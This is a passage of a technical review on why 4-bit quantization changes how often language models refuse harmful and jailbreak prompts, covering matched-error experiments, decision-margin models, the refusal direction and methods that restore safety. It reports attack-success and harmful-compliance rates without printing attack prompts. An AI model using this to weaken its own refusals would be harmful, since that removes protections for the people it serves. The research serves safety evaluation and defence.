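If a 4-bit copy of a model refuses less often than the original, the cause might be the size of the changes to its weights, or it might be which weights moved up and which moved down. In November 2026, Kaya separated these two possible causes by giving models artificial weight errors as large as the real ones but arranged differently. Some of these arrangements move the largest weights further than real rounding does, so the experiment is also relevant to the tail hypothesis.

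### Two shifts with opposite signs

Kaya compared Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B with copies rounded to 4 bits in groups of 64 weights, using the same prompts for each copy and its original. In one setting, the model received 562 harmful requests, each with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and had to continue the reply. In the other, it received 400 jailbreak prompts and began the reply itself. An 8-bit copy of each model showed how much the results vary when rounding errors are very small.

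When Kaya supplied the start of the reply, the judge model classified 18.0% of the original Qwen2.5-3B's replies as harmful and 24.2% of its 4-bit copy's, a rise of 6.2 points. The rise estimated from human labels was 19.4 points, with a 95% interval from 6.0 to 33.4. The interval is wide because Kaya, the only annotator, labelled just 25 of the 393 pairs in which the judge had found neither reply harmful, so each of those labels represents about 16 prompts. The direction of the change is more certain than its size, because among the pairs in which the judge classified only one reply as harmful, Kaya found only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9.

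Llama-3.2-3B's 4-bit copy, by contrast, complied with the jailbreak prompts less often, by 10.3 percentage points: 54 prompts changed from compliance to refusal and 13 from refusal to compliance. Kaya first saw this drop on 200 other prompts and then confirmed it on these 400. Qwen3-4B's compliance rose by 10 points on the first set but only 3.8 on the second, where the rise was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. Kaya found no significant shift in any model's 8-bit copy.

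The Llama copy had not become better at recognising harm. Its refusal rate also rose by 5.7 points on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, although this comparison was exploratory. It refused plain harmless requests about as often as before. When Kaya started the model's replies to the same jailbreak prompts with a generic compliant opening, the drop in compliance disappeared, so the drop seems to depend on how the model begins its reply.

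General damage doesn't explain the shifts either. Kaya measured this damage by the probability each copy assigned to the original model's replies to harmless prompts. By this measure, the 4-bit floating-point format MXFP4 did the most damage to Qwen2.5-3B but barely changed its rate of harmful replies. Llama-3.2-3B had the least damage of the three models from 4-bit rounding but the largest shift on jailbreak prompts.

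Differences between programs are a smaller concern here than in the audits with the largest AWQ and GPTQ losses. Kaya sent identical tokens to two programs running unquantized weights and found no significant difference between them. *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison* (2026) reports a similar check on two models that choose between fixed options. Switching programs at 16 bits generally changed fewer decisions than rounding to 8 bits did, and rounding to 4 bits changed far more than either. If switching programs did inflate the AWQ and GPTQ losses, the cause is therefore more likely to be a difference in conversation format than in arithmetic.

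### Errors of the same size in other patterns

For each weight matrix *W*, Kaya computed the rounding error *E* and used it to build nine unrounded models. One used *W* − *E*, which reverses the sign of every error. Three shuffled the errors among the weights in each group of 64. Three more replaced the errors with Gaussian noise of the same total size in each row. The last two used half and twice the real error.

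Before testing behaviour, Kaya checked that adding *E* to the original weights gave almost the same probabilities and first tokens as the real 4-bit copies. In a first behavioural test on 150 prompts, Qwen2.5-3B shifted by 0.7 points with the added error and by 4.7 in the real copy, but there were too few prompts to tell whether the two differed. When Kaya reran the test on all the prompts, the shifts in both models were within 1.4 points of those in the real copies. The table shows the changes from the original model, in percentage points.

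| Error added to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B: harmful continuations | Llama-3.2-3B: compliance with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Sign reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

The shifts caused by the six random errors averaged +0.4 points in Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 in Llama-3.2-3B, and neither average differs clearly from zero. Scaling the real error changed behaviour almost in proportion. Reversing its sign reversed the estimated shift, although neither reversed result is significant by itself. Half the real error made Llama-3.2-3B 5.8 points less compliant but hardly changed the probabilities it gave to harmless text.

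A linear approximation gives the same pattern. Let *m* be the model's decision margin for refusing a prompt, that is, how far refusing leads complying. For small errors *e*ᵢ in weights *w*ᵢ,

*m*(*W* + *E*) ≈ *m*(*W*) + Σᵢ (∂*m*/∂*w*ᵢ) · *e*ᵢ

Doubling every error doubles the sum, and reversing the sign of every error reverses the sign of the sum. Shuffling the errors makes the terms mostly cancel. In a model with 3 billion weights, a correlation of only 0.0001 between the errors and the gradients would make the sum about five times as large as it typically is for random errors, even if no single error were large.

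Kaya concludes that both shifts depend on the specific rounding error and not just on its size. That seems right, but it doesn't show that rounding errors differ in kind from random ones. In Llama-3.2-3B, random errors produced shifts from −7.3 to +6.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 5. Rounding produced a shift of −10.3 points, which is within two standard deviations of the random errors' average, so it could be an unusually large result from a similar distribution. Rounding is deterministic, so everyone who makes the same build gets the same rounding error. The evidence for a difference in kind is stronger in Qwen2.5-3B, where the shift from rounding was more than twice as large as the shift from any random error.

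Other evidence suggests that real rounding errors have a larger effect than random noise. Kaya cites an experiment by Razan and Shivam (2026) on the margin at the first token of a reply, where real 4-bit rounding changed more decisions than a random-noise model predicted. For performance in general, Kaya cites Gong and colleagues (2024), who found that rounding errors and artificial errors of equal size had similar effects in some model families but not in others.

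Different quantizers also produce different shifts. AWQ raised Qwen2.5-3B's harmful continuations by 4.8 points, nearly as much as plain rounding, but hardly changed Llama-3.2-3B's compliance. Q4_K_M caused no significant shift in either model. Its 5 bits per weight can't be the reason, because plain rounding in groups of 32 uses as many and still shifted Qwen2.5-3B by 4.1 points.

These results come from three small models. Kaya ran the matched errors in full on only two of them, each in the one setting where it had shifted. Each model gave one reply per prompt, always choosing the most probable token. Six random draws give only a rough idea of what an error of this size can do. The judge supplied all the labels for these comparisons, and it missed many harmful replies in the one test Kaya checked by hand.

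### What the matched errors suggest about large weights

Plain rounding moves a weight by at most about half a step, however large the weight is. In a group of 64 normally distributed weights, the smallest and largest are typically 4.7 standard deviations apart. Dividing that range into 15 equal steps makes each step 0.31 standard deviations, so no weight moves by more than about 0.16. The root-mean-square error should then be about 0.09 standard deviations, which agrees with the median relative errors of 0.094 and 0.093 that Kaya measured in the two models.

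The largest weight in each group changes even less, as it does under absmax scaling, so both shifts occurred in a format that represents large weights well. This suggests that refusal can change without special damage to those weights, but Kaya did not separate the errors by weight size.

The random errors allow a slightly more direct check. Shuffling gives the largest weight in a group an error taken at random from the group, and Gaussian noise also treats it like any other weight. The largest weights therefore moved further in all six random versions than under real rounding. On average, these versions did not comply with harmful requests more often, as they should have if refusal depended on keeping the largest weights nearly exact. But the test is mild, because an error of half a step is at most about 7% of the largest weight in an ordinary group, far less than the error when a quantizer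 clips an outlier.

Shuffling also changes which error falls on which weight for large and small weights at once. The real pattern might matter mainly because of the particular errors on large weights, even though those errors are small. Testing this would require shuffling the errors of the large weights alone, then those of the other weights alone.

One result hints that large weights may matter indirectly, through how coarsely quantization rounds their neighbours. Shuffling keeps the larger errors around an outlier in the same group, while Kaya's Gaussian noise spreads the error evenly along the row. In Llama-3.2-3B, the shuffled errors lowered compliance by an average of 4.8 points, while the Gaussian errors raised it by 2.5. But with only three draws of each, the difference could be due to chance, and Qwen2.5-3B showed almost no difference. The shuffled errors also made Llama refuse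 more, whereas the tail hypothesis is meant to explain why quantized models refuse less.

### Choices that were nearly tied

If a model is much more likely to refuse than to comply, a small change in its weights will rarely reverse the choice, but if the two are almost tied, nearly any change might. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) credits Dutta and colleagues (2024) with explaining changed answers by this margin between options. Kaya reports that the refusals lost in Razan and Shivam's experiment were the weakest in the original model.

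Evidence from other tasks is stronger. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* tested 50 quantized models and found that uncertain responses were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. The study also used preference training to alter the models' uncertainty and presents the result as evidence that uncertainty causes the changes.

Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, give the idea a precise form for reward models, which assign a score to each reply. The margin *m* is the difference between the scores of two replies, and rounding adds an error to it. If that error is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the probability that the model's preference reverses is

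P(flip) = Φ(−|*m*|/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A margin of one σ gives a 16% chance of reversal, a margin of two σ about 2%, and a margin of three about 0.1%.

In tests of 30 combinations of model and quantizer, 88.9% to 100% of reversed decisions had original margins below two σ. The formula overestimated the total number of reversals in every combination, typically by 20% to 45%, but it predicted well which decisions were at risk. It also helps explain why small models are fragile. Under NF4, the share of decisions within two σ fell from 24.9% in a model with 0.6 billion weights to 7.0% in one with 8 billion.

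The formula was less accurate for chat models used as judges to choose between two replies. For one of them, it predicted that 23.6% of decisions would change, but 37.6% did, including some with margins of three to five σ. Refusals also come from chat models, so this failure is probably more relevant to refusal than the formula's success with reward models.

Many decisions can change while the refusal rate stays almost the same. If a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and its margins are normally distributed, adding noise with a standard deviation 0.3 times that of the margins changes about 4% of its decisions. The refusal rate falls only to 89%, because some compliant replies become refusals. In Kaya's 8-bit copies, many labels also changed while the rates barely changed.

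Random sampling can also reverse near-ties. When Kaya sampled replies instead of always taking the most probable token, two runs of the original Llama-3.2-3B differed on 18.9% of prompts. A run of the original and a run of the 4-bit copy differed only slightly more often, on 19.4%. Both figures come from the setting with a supplied start, where Llama showed no overall shift.

The entropy of a reply's first token, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible tokens, may not be enough to identify the builds at risk. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 146* found almost no correlation (0.08) between changes in this entropy and the loss of safety. AWQ raised the entropy and GPTQ lowered it, yet some builds of each kind lost refusals. But the comparison covers only 11 quantized builds, and entropy is not the same as the margin between refusing and complying, because a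 model can split its probability between two apologies and still be certain to refuse.

### Shrinkage, noise and a common shift

Rounding could change the margins in several ways at once. The new margin can be written as

*m*′ = *c*·*m* + *b* + ε

where *c* stretches or shrinks all margins, *b* shifts them all by the same amount, and ε is noise that differs between prompts. The three terms have different consequences for refusal.

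Wu, Dhiman and Koshiyama proposed shrinkage as the explanation in August 2026. According to Kaya, they studied sixteen models and found that quantization shrinks decision margins instead of adding random noise, with different effects on different kinds of decision. Multiplying a margin by a positive number never changes its sign, so shrinkage alone would not reverse any decision in a model that always takes its preferred choice. It can change decisions when there is also noise, or when the model samples its choices. Halving every margin makes the same amount of noise twice as large relative to the margins. With sampling, if a lead of 3 in log-odds gives a 95% chance of refusal, shrinking it to 2 reduces that chance to 88%.

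Zero-mean noise, as in the reward-model study, reverses near-ties in both directions. If the margins are normally distributed, this moves the refusal rate towards 50%. A model that refuses most harmful prompts should therefore refuse fewer, and one that complies with most should refuse more. Shrinkage would have the same effect on sampled replies, but a common shift *b* can raise or lower the refusal rate from any starting point.

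Llama-3.2-3B's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, away from 50%, so neither noise nor shrinkage explains it well. Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2%, which is towards 50%, but random errors of the same size had almost no average effect on that model, so noise alone probably isn't the cause. A shift shared by many prompts fits both results better, especially since the effect grew with the error and reversed when the error's sign was reversed. Such a shift would also fit Llama's more frequent refusal of harmless requests that resemble jailbreaks. Those requests probably had small margins, while plain harmless requests were too far from a refusal to change.

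This reading is indirect, because Kaya measured replies, not margins. Khan and Tiwari (2026), in *Sirius-Tiamat*, measured margins in a different kind of model, a 421-million-weight encoder that reads a question and picks one of several named options. They tested Wu and colleagues' proposal and found that the margins had shifted by an offset instead of shrinking. For rounding, a linear fit to the margins predicted the share of changed decisions on new items to within 1.1 percentage points. The original margin also predicted well which decisions would change under 4-bit rounding. When a changed decision was compared with an unchanged one, the changed one had the smaller original margin about 91% of the time.

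The size of the rounding error still strongly affects how many decisions change. In the same encoder, 4-bit rounding changed 76% of decisions when each matrix had a single scale, 9.6% when each channel had its own scale, and 5.5% when each group of 32 weights did. A large enough error will damage almost any ability. Kaya's results suggest that, at the error sizes typical of 4-bit formats with small groups, the pattern of the errors determines whether refusals rise or fall.

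That may also reconcile Kaya's results with the earlier finding by Chang and colleagues that different quantizers make large errors on the same passages. The errors of pairs of methods had an average correlation of 0.82, and the size of a model's activations before quantization helped predict those errors. So the original model may largely determine how large the error is on a given input, while the particular build determines whether that error favours refusing or complying.

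### A refusal direction that survives

Quantization hardly moves the refusal direction, so damage to that direction is unlikely to explain changes in refusal. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, computed the direction for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones. After 8-bit rounding or 4-bit AWQ, the new direction had a cosine similarity of 0.99 to 0.996 with the original, an angle of at most about 8 degrees. The most effective direction also came from the same layer and token position as before.

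Removing the direction from the compressed models' activations still made them answer many more harmful requests, and adding it still made them refuse harmless ones. Pruned models, which had some weights set to zero, had much less similar directions, with cosines from 0.34 to 0.90. Chhabra and Khalili argue that this explains why quantized models are safer than pruned ones.

Their evidence for that step is weak. They report attack success only for the pruned models and rely on earlier work for the safety of the quantized ones. One pruned Llama-2 model had a cosine of 0.35, yet its attack success on plain harmful requests rose only from 16% to 17%. Some of the low cosines come from comparing directions at different layers or token positions, so they may exaggerate how much the mechanism changed.

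A preserved direction doesn't guarantee preserved refusals, since it also survived in those of Kadadekar's builds that had stopped refusing most harmful requests. Researchers compute the direction by subtracting the average activations on one set of prompts from those on another, which suggests a reason. If rounding adds the same vector **c** to the activations on every prompt, **c** cancels in the subtraction and the direction stays exactly the same. But every prompt's projection onto that direction changes by the same amount, which could reverse the model's decision on prompts where refusing and complying were nearly tied. This would be one way to produce the common shift *b*.

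Kaya measured these projections at the point where the model begins to generate. In 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, the rounding error lowered the average projection onto the original refusal direction by 0.80, as expected if the model had become more willing to comply. Reversing the error raised the projection by 0.13. In Llama-3.2-3B, the rounding error raised it by 0.13 and the reversed error lowered it by the same amount. So far, these changes fit the behaviour of both models.

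The projection did not reliably predict behaviour, though. One set of Gaussian errors lowered Qwen2.5-3B's projection by 0.66 and MXFP4 lowered it by 0.61, but neither made the model clearly more compliant. On the jailbreak prompts, the 4-bit copy's projection fell by 1.42, but its compliance hardly changed. In Llama-3.2-3B, doubling the error caused the largest rise in refusals but moved the projection towards compliance. Across all builds, the correlations between changes in projection and changes in compliance were −0.44 and −0.54 in the two models. Only the second was statistically significant, and it barely passed the threshold. Refusal must therefore also depend on something this measurement misses, perhaps other directions or later steps in the reply.

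Large values may affect refusal more directly when the key-value cache is rounded instead of the weights. *The Channel Geometry of Refusal* covers eleven models with 3.8 to 72 billion weights, and attributes their lost refusals to whether the channels that carry refusal overlap with the outlier channels. In some models, it finds, outliers cause rounding to destroy the safety signal, while in others the outliers seem to be part of that signal. The second group is the closest known parallel to the tail hypothesis, but its outliers are activations, not weights.

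## Protecting selected weights during quantization

If 4-bit models refuse less because quantization stores a few large weights inaccurately, keeping those weights exact should restore refusal. Storing the largest 0.1% separately adds only about 0.05 bits per weight. The published remedies test this hypothesis less directly, because they protect far more weights, retrain the model, or change what the quantizer minimizes.

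### Critical Weight Protection

In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026) score each weight by how sensitive safety is to it, minus how sensitive general ability is:

SafeScore(*w*) = I_safe(*w*) − β · I_gen(*w*)

Each I is the squared gradient of a loss with respect to the weight, averaged over 128 examples. I_safe uses harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset, and I_gen uses ordinary instructions. β is normally 1, so a weight with squared gradients of 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for general ability scores 0.7. A weight with squared gradients of 5.0 for both gets a score of zero, even though an error in it would harm safety more than an error in the first weight.

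The method adds a similar score for fairness and ranks the weights by the sum. It keeps the top-ranked weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits with AWQ. The ranking uses squared gradients, so it has no built-in preference for large weights.

The main experiments keep the top 60% of the weights at 16 bits, which gives an average of

0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight

before counting the record of which weights are protected. An ordinary 8-bit copy would be smaller. This is also nothing like protecting a rare tail. Even if the method chose the largest 60% of normally distributed weights, they would start only 0.52 standard deviations from the mean.

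The table shows the share of replies that a judge model rated safe on MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful prompts in each language. LLM.int8() is an 8-bit method.

| Model | Language | Original | LLM.int8() | AWQ, 4 bits | AWQ with protection, 11.2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | English | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.7% | 92.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Korean | 50.9% | 49.8% | 45.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemma-7B | Arabic | 57.1% | 58.8% | 56.0% | 62.4% |
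| Llama-3.1-8B | English | 83.3% | 83.1% | 80.6% | 90.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Korean | 15.2% | 13.3% | 9.6% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Arabic | 31.9% | 28.3% | 24.7% | 89.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | English | 87.1% | 88.1% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Korean | 81.3% | 81.8% | 80.2% | 90.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Arabic | 81.4% | 81.8% | 77.6% | 89.1% |

In Korean and Arabic, every protected copy scored higher than its original, and the Llama copy scored 51 points higher in Korean. Preservation can't easily explain this, because keeping weights exact should at best restore a model's original behaviour.

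Much of that jump came from safe replies replacing invalid ones, meaning replies that were unintelligible or irrelevant, rather than unsafe ones. The judge rated 58.1% of the original Llama's Korean replies invalid. Even if every unsafe reply had become safe, at least 24 of the 51 points must have come from replies that used to be invalid. By the same reasoning, at least 35 of the 57 points in Arabic did too.

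Invalid replies also explain why AWQ appeared to damage this model. In Arabic, its share of safe replies fell by 7.2 points, but its share of unsafe replies also fell, by 10.3 points, while invalid replies rose by 17.8 points. Gemma's loss in Korean looks more genuine because its share of unsafe replies rose by 4.1 points.

Quantization does little damage on English tests of attack success, so protection has little to repair. The clearest loss under AWQ was on Do-Not-Answer, a set of 939 requests that a model should refuse, where Gemma's attack success rate rose from 5.4% to 8.0%. Protecting the selected weights lowered it to 6.6%, undoing just over half of the rise. Protecting randomly chosen weights might have worked as well. If a shift in refusal is roughly the sum of small contributions from all the weights, as the linear approximation suggests, exempting a random 60% of them from rounding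 should remove about 60% of the shift on average.

Al Hakim and colleagues also tested smaller fractions on Llama-3.1-8B and compared their score with weight times gradient, which favours large weights. The table gives attack success rates on Do-Not-Answer and on HEx-PHI, a set of 300 harmful prompts. For HEx-PHI, they sampled 49 replies to each prompt and counted the worst one.

| Share kept at 16 bits | Average bits | Do-Not-Answer, their score | Do-Not-Answer, weight × gradient | HEx-PHI, their score | HEx-PHI, weight × gradient |
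|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 11.2 | 4.3% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 8.3% |
| 40% | 8.8 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 4.8% | 3.4% | 6.7% | 9.3% |

Both scores use the same storage in each row, so this is a fair comparison of two ways to choose weights. The score that favours large weights did better on Do-Not-Answer and worse on HEx-PHI at every fraction. The widest gap on HEx-PHI is eight prompts. Plain AWQ had already left this model slightly harder to attack than the original on both tests, so there were no lost refusals to restore.

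With 20% of its weights protected, Llama scored 73.8% on the multiple-choice test SafetyBench, compared with 75.9% when AWQ rounded all of them. Keeping a fifth of the weights exact shouldn't make a model worse, so this result suggests that the protected copies differ from plain AWQ in some other way.

A control experiment suggests that the choice of weights matters, at least for fairness. Al Hakim and colleagues reversed the fairness score in Gemma, so the method protected weights that mattered for general ability but not for fairness. The resulting copy did worse than plain AWQ on a test of stereotypes, although 60% of its weights were still exact. They didn't run this control for safety.

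### Q-resafe with and without retraining

*Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2025) describes a method that normally retrains the quantized model. In one experiment the researchers left out the retraining, which makes it a more direct test of whether preserving weights preserves refusal. They ranked the original model's weights by weight times gradient, kept the top ones at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4. By default the method keeps 60% of weights at 16 bits, and the paper gives no other figure for this experiment, so these "4-bit" models probably also average 11.2 bits per weight.

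The original Llama-2-7B-Chat had an attack success rate of between 18.2% and 29.8% across six sampling settings that can draw out harmful replies. AWQ raised it to between 30.3% and 42.4%, and protecting the selected weights lowered it to between 18.4% and 30.6%. For this model and Gemma-7B, protection removed at least 87% of the rise in every setting. A random selection should remove only about 60%, so the ranking probably helped.

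However, rounding may not have caused the whole rise. AWQ did nearly as much damage at 8 bits as at 4 bits. In the setting with the largest rise, attack success was 25.1% for the original model, 39.1% at 8 bits and 42.4% at 4 bits. Evenly spaced 8-bit levels are about 17 times closer together than 4-bit ones, so rounding to them should do far less harm, and Kaya found no significant shift in any 8-bit copy. Some other difference between the AWQ copies and the original, such as the software or conversation format, may have contributed.

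The full method starts with a set of prompts. For each one, the original model writes the preferred reply and the quantized copy writes the rejected one. DPO then trains the copy towards the original's replies, with the new weights restricted to

Q = Q⁰ + Quant(M ⊙ AB)

Here Q⁰ holds the rounded weights, and the update AB is the product of two thin matrices. The mask M has a 1 for each weight that training may change and a 0 for the rest, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Quant rounds the update to the copy's format. The program recalculates the mask every 1,000 steps, because the ranking changes as the model learns.

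The next table shows attack success for Llama-2-7B-Chat, which was 0.3% before quantization.

| Bits | Q-resafe | AWQ | LLM-QAT | AQLM | QLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.6% | 10.5% | 15.1% | 17.1% | 41.7% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 17.4% | 16.9% | 18.5% | 42.3% |
| 3 | 5.9% | 29.5% | 25.4% | 28.6% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 38.6% | 36.9% | 40.1% | 82.0% |

Q-resafe had the lowest rate at every bit width, although at 2 bits its rate was far above the original model's. AQLM, LLM-QAT and QLoRA also train on ordinary chat text, so their rates reflect both rounding and training. QLoRA was almost as unsafe at 8 bits as at 4, which suggests that training caused most of its loss of safety at those widths.

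Chen and colleagues then varied τ, the share of weights that retraining may change.

| τ | Attack success | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.6% | 2.1 |
| 0.8 | 1.6% | 1.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.8% | 1.2 |
| 0.4 | 5.5% | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 13.9% | 0.5 |
| 0 | 42.2% | none |

The paper confusingly describes both τ = 1 and τ = 0 as having no selection step. By its own definition, training updates every weight at τ = 1 and none at τ = 0. The 42.2% is therefore the result for an unpatched model, and it nearly matches the 42.3% for plain QLoRA. The gap between 1.6% and 42.2% compares full retraining with no retraining, although Chen and colleagues take it as evidence that selecting the right weights is critical.

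Updating only selected weights made the repair faster but no more effective. Updating the top 60% of weights worked almost as well as updating all of them and took a little over half the time. Updating the top 20% still achieved about 70% of the improvement. The paper doesn't include a comparison with a random 20%, which might have done much worse or about as well.

Ordinary DPO without weight selection did just as well. It lowered attack success to 2.4% in a QLoRA model and 1.5% in an LLM-QAT model, compared with 2.4% and 1.6% for Q-resafe. Supervised training lowered it only to 26.9% and 12.4%. Most of the repair therefore comes from preference training. Such training can also teach refusal through weights that previously had little role in it, so its success is weak evidence about which weights originally produced refusal.

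### Changing what the quantizer minimizes

Two other methods recover some safety without choosing any weights to protect. In *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, Wee, Kim and colleagues use the fact that a layer's output W**x** stays the same if W becomes WT and **x** becomes T⁻¹**x**, for any invertible matrix T. Rounding WT produces different errors from rounding W, so a program can search for a T that makes the rounding errors less harmful.

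Earlier methods of this kind look for the T that best reproduces the original model's outputs. Wee and colleagues instead minimize

L = KL(p_FT ‖ p_Q) − α · KL(p_PT ‖ p_Q)

where p_Q, p_FT and p_PT are the next-token probabilities of the quantized copy, the fine-tuned original and the pretrained model from which it came. The loss pulls the copy towards the fine-tuned model and pushes it away from the pretrained one. The pull covers the 500 tokens that the fine-tuned model considers most likely, and the push covers the 500 whose probabilities fine-tuning changed most. The search uses 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no safety data.

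The restriction to 500 tokens matters. If both terms cover the whole vocabulary, the loss is, apart from a constant,

−Σ (p_FT − α·p_PT) · log p_Q

If fine-tuning cut a token's probability below α times its pretrained value, the bracket is negative, and the loss falls without limit as p_Q approaches zero. So the paper's appendix can't be right that the loss with α = 1 is lowest when the copy matches the fine-tuned model exactly. In practice, the full-vocabulary version at α = 1 raised perplexity to 69,031, while the restricted version kept it at 8.43.

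With weights and activations both at 4 bits, the best earlier method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's SafetyBench accuracy from 62.6% to 57.5%. The new loss, with α = 0.75, raised it to 60.1%, recovering about half of the drop. The gains over the earlier method were much smaller for Llama-2-7B (0.8 points) and Qwen2-7B (0.3 points).

Wee and colleagues also tried four objectives in the same program. Minimizing squared error gave the lowest output error, as expected, but also the lowest safety score, 57.2%. This supports the weaker claim that a quantizer can reduce average error without preserving safety. The 2.9-point gap may be slightly overstated, since they chose α using the same benchmark, and the neighbouring values of 0.5 and 1.0 scored 58.1% and 59.0%.

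SafetyBench is also a poor measure of refusal, because a model with its refusal direction removed can score as well as the original. The paper's only test of refusal itself was on Qwen2-7B, where the new loss gave the best combination of SafetyBench accuracy and resistance to attacks.

In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) used quantization to fix a different problem, the loss of refusals after further fine-tuning. They trained a linear classifier at each layer of the original chat model to separate activations on harmful and harmless prompts. They then fine-tuned the model, which weakened its refusals, and quantized the result to 8 bits, learning scaling factors and weight-clipping thresholds during quantization.

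For harmless prompts, the program kept each layer's output close to that of the fine-tuned model. For harmful prompts, it minimized

λ · log(1 + exp(−(**v** · **h** + *b*)))

where **h** is the layer's activation after rounding, **v** and *b* define the classifier's boundary, and λ sets the weight of this term. Apart from λ, the penalty is about 3.05 if the activation scores −3, on the harmless side of the boundary, and only about 0.05 if it scores +3, on the harmful side. This makes harmful requests easier for later layers to recognise.

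After fine-tuning on data with 10% harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 44.2% of test prompts. Q-realign cut this to 8.7%, while accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 48.3% to 47.8%. Q-realign also cut the share of harmful replies from 67.1% to 4.0% in Gemma2-9B and from 60.4% to 5.8% in Qwen2.5-7B.

Preserving weights can't explain this recovery, because the fine-tuned models had already lost many of their refusals and an exact copy would refuse just as rarely. The program can even clip the largest weights if that lowers its loss. Tan and colleagues thus show that a suitable quantizer can add refusals, which fits Kaya's finding that the pattern of errors affects whether a model refuses more or less.

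Both methods show that refusal can be restored without singling out large weights. Damage to those weights may still have originally caused the loss of refusals, because a change in one part of a model can compensate for damage in another.

### The missing comparison at equal storage

A better test would compare versions of one model that have the same file size and differ only in which weights they protect: the largest, those with the highest safety scores, or a random selection. Adding a version in a uniform format with the same average number of bits would show whether protecting selected weights is worth the space. The model should be one whose plain 4-bit copy clearly refuses less often than the original, unlike the Llama model in the comparison of two scores.

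The protected share should also be small. *WINDQuant* (2026), which concerns general performance and not safety, protects only 2% to 3% of the weights, at 8 bits. With 3% protected and the rest at 4 bits, the average is 0.03 × 8 + 0.97 × 4 = 4.12 bits per weight. The paper's formula leaves out the record of which weights are protected. If those weights were scattered at random, the record would add at least 0.19 bits per weight. A fair comparison has to count this, because it is more than the 0.12 bits added by the extra precision.

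If the tail hypothesis is right, protecting the largest 0.1% of weights should restore most of the lost refusals, while protecting a random 0.1% should restore almost none. If the loss instead comes from many small errors that happen to push in the same direction, protecting the largest weights should help little more than protecting random ones.

Even if protecting the largest weights restored refusal, the cause would be ambiguous under absmax scaling, because removing an outlier from a block also gives its neighbours a smaller quantization step. Another version of the test could separate these effects by setting the scale without the large weights, as before, but storing those weights with deliberate errors. If refusal still returned, the benefit must have come from the neighbours.

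No published study appears to have made this comparison with refusal as the outcome. Al Hakim and colleagues came close when they tested two scores for selecting weights, but they did not include selection at random or by size alone. Kaya points out a similar gap in earlier audits of quantized models, none of which compared rounding with another weight error of the same size.

*Lost in Refusal* (2026) does include random selections at equal storage, though it selects whole layers and doesn't measure safety. The researchers ranked a model's layers by their role in refusal, then stored the top three at 8 bits, the bottom six at 2 bits, and the rest at 4, keeping the average at 4.0. Perplexity was 7.81, lower than under any of 43 random plans with the same number of layers at each bit width, which ranged from 8.19 to 12.61. The researchers didn't test a ranking unrelated to refusal, so the plan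 may have succeeded simply because it kept generally important layers out of the 2-bit group. On the model's main task, the refusal-based plan scored 4.78, which was better than three random plans (3.69 to 4.15) but worse than storing every layer at 4 bits (6.09).
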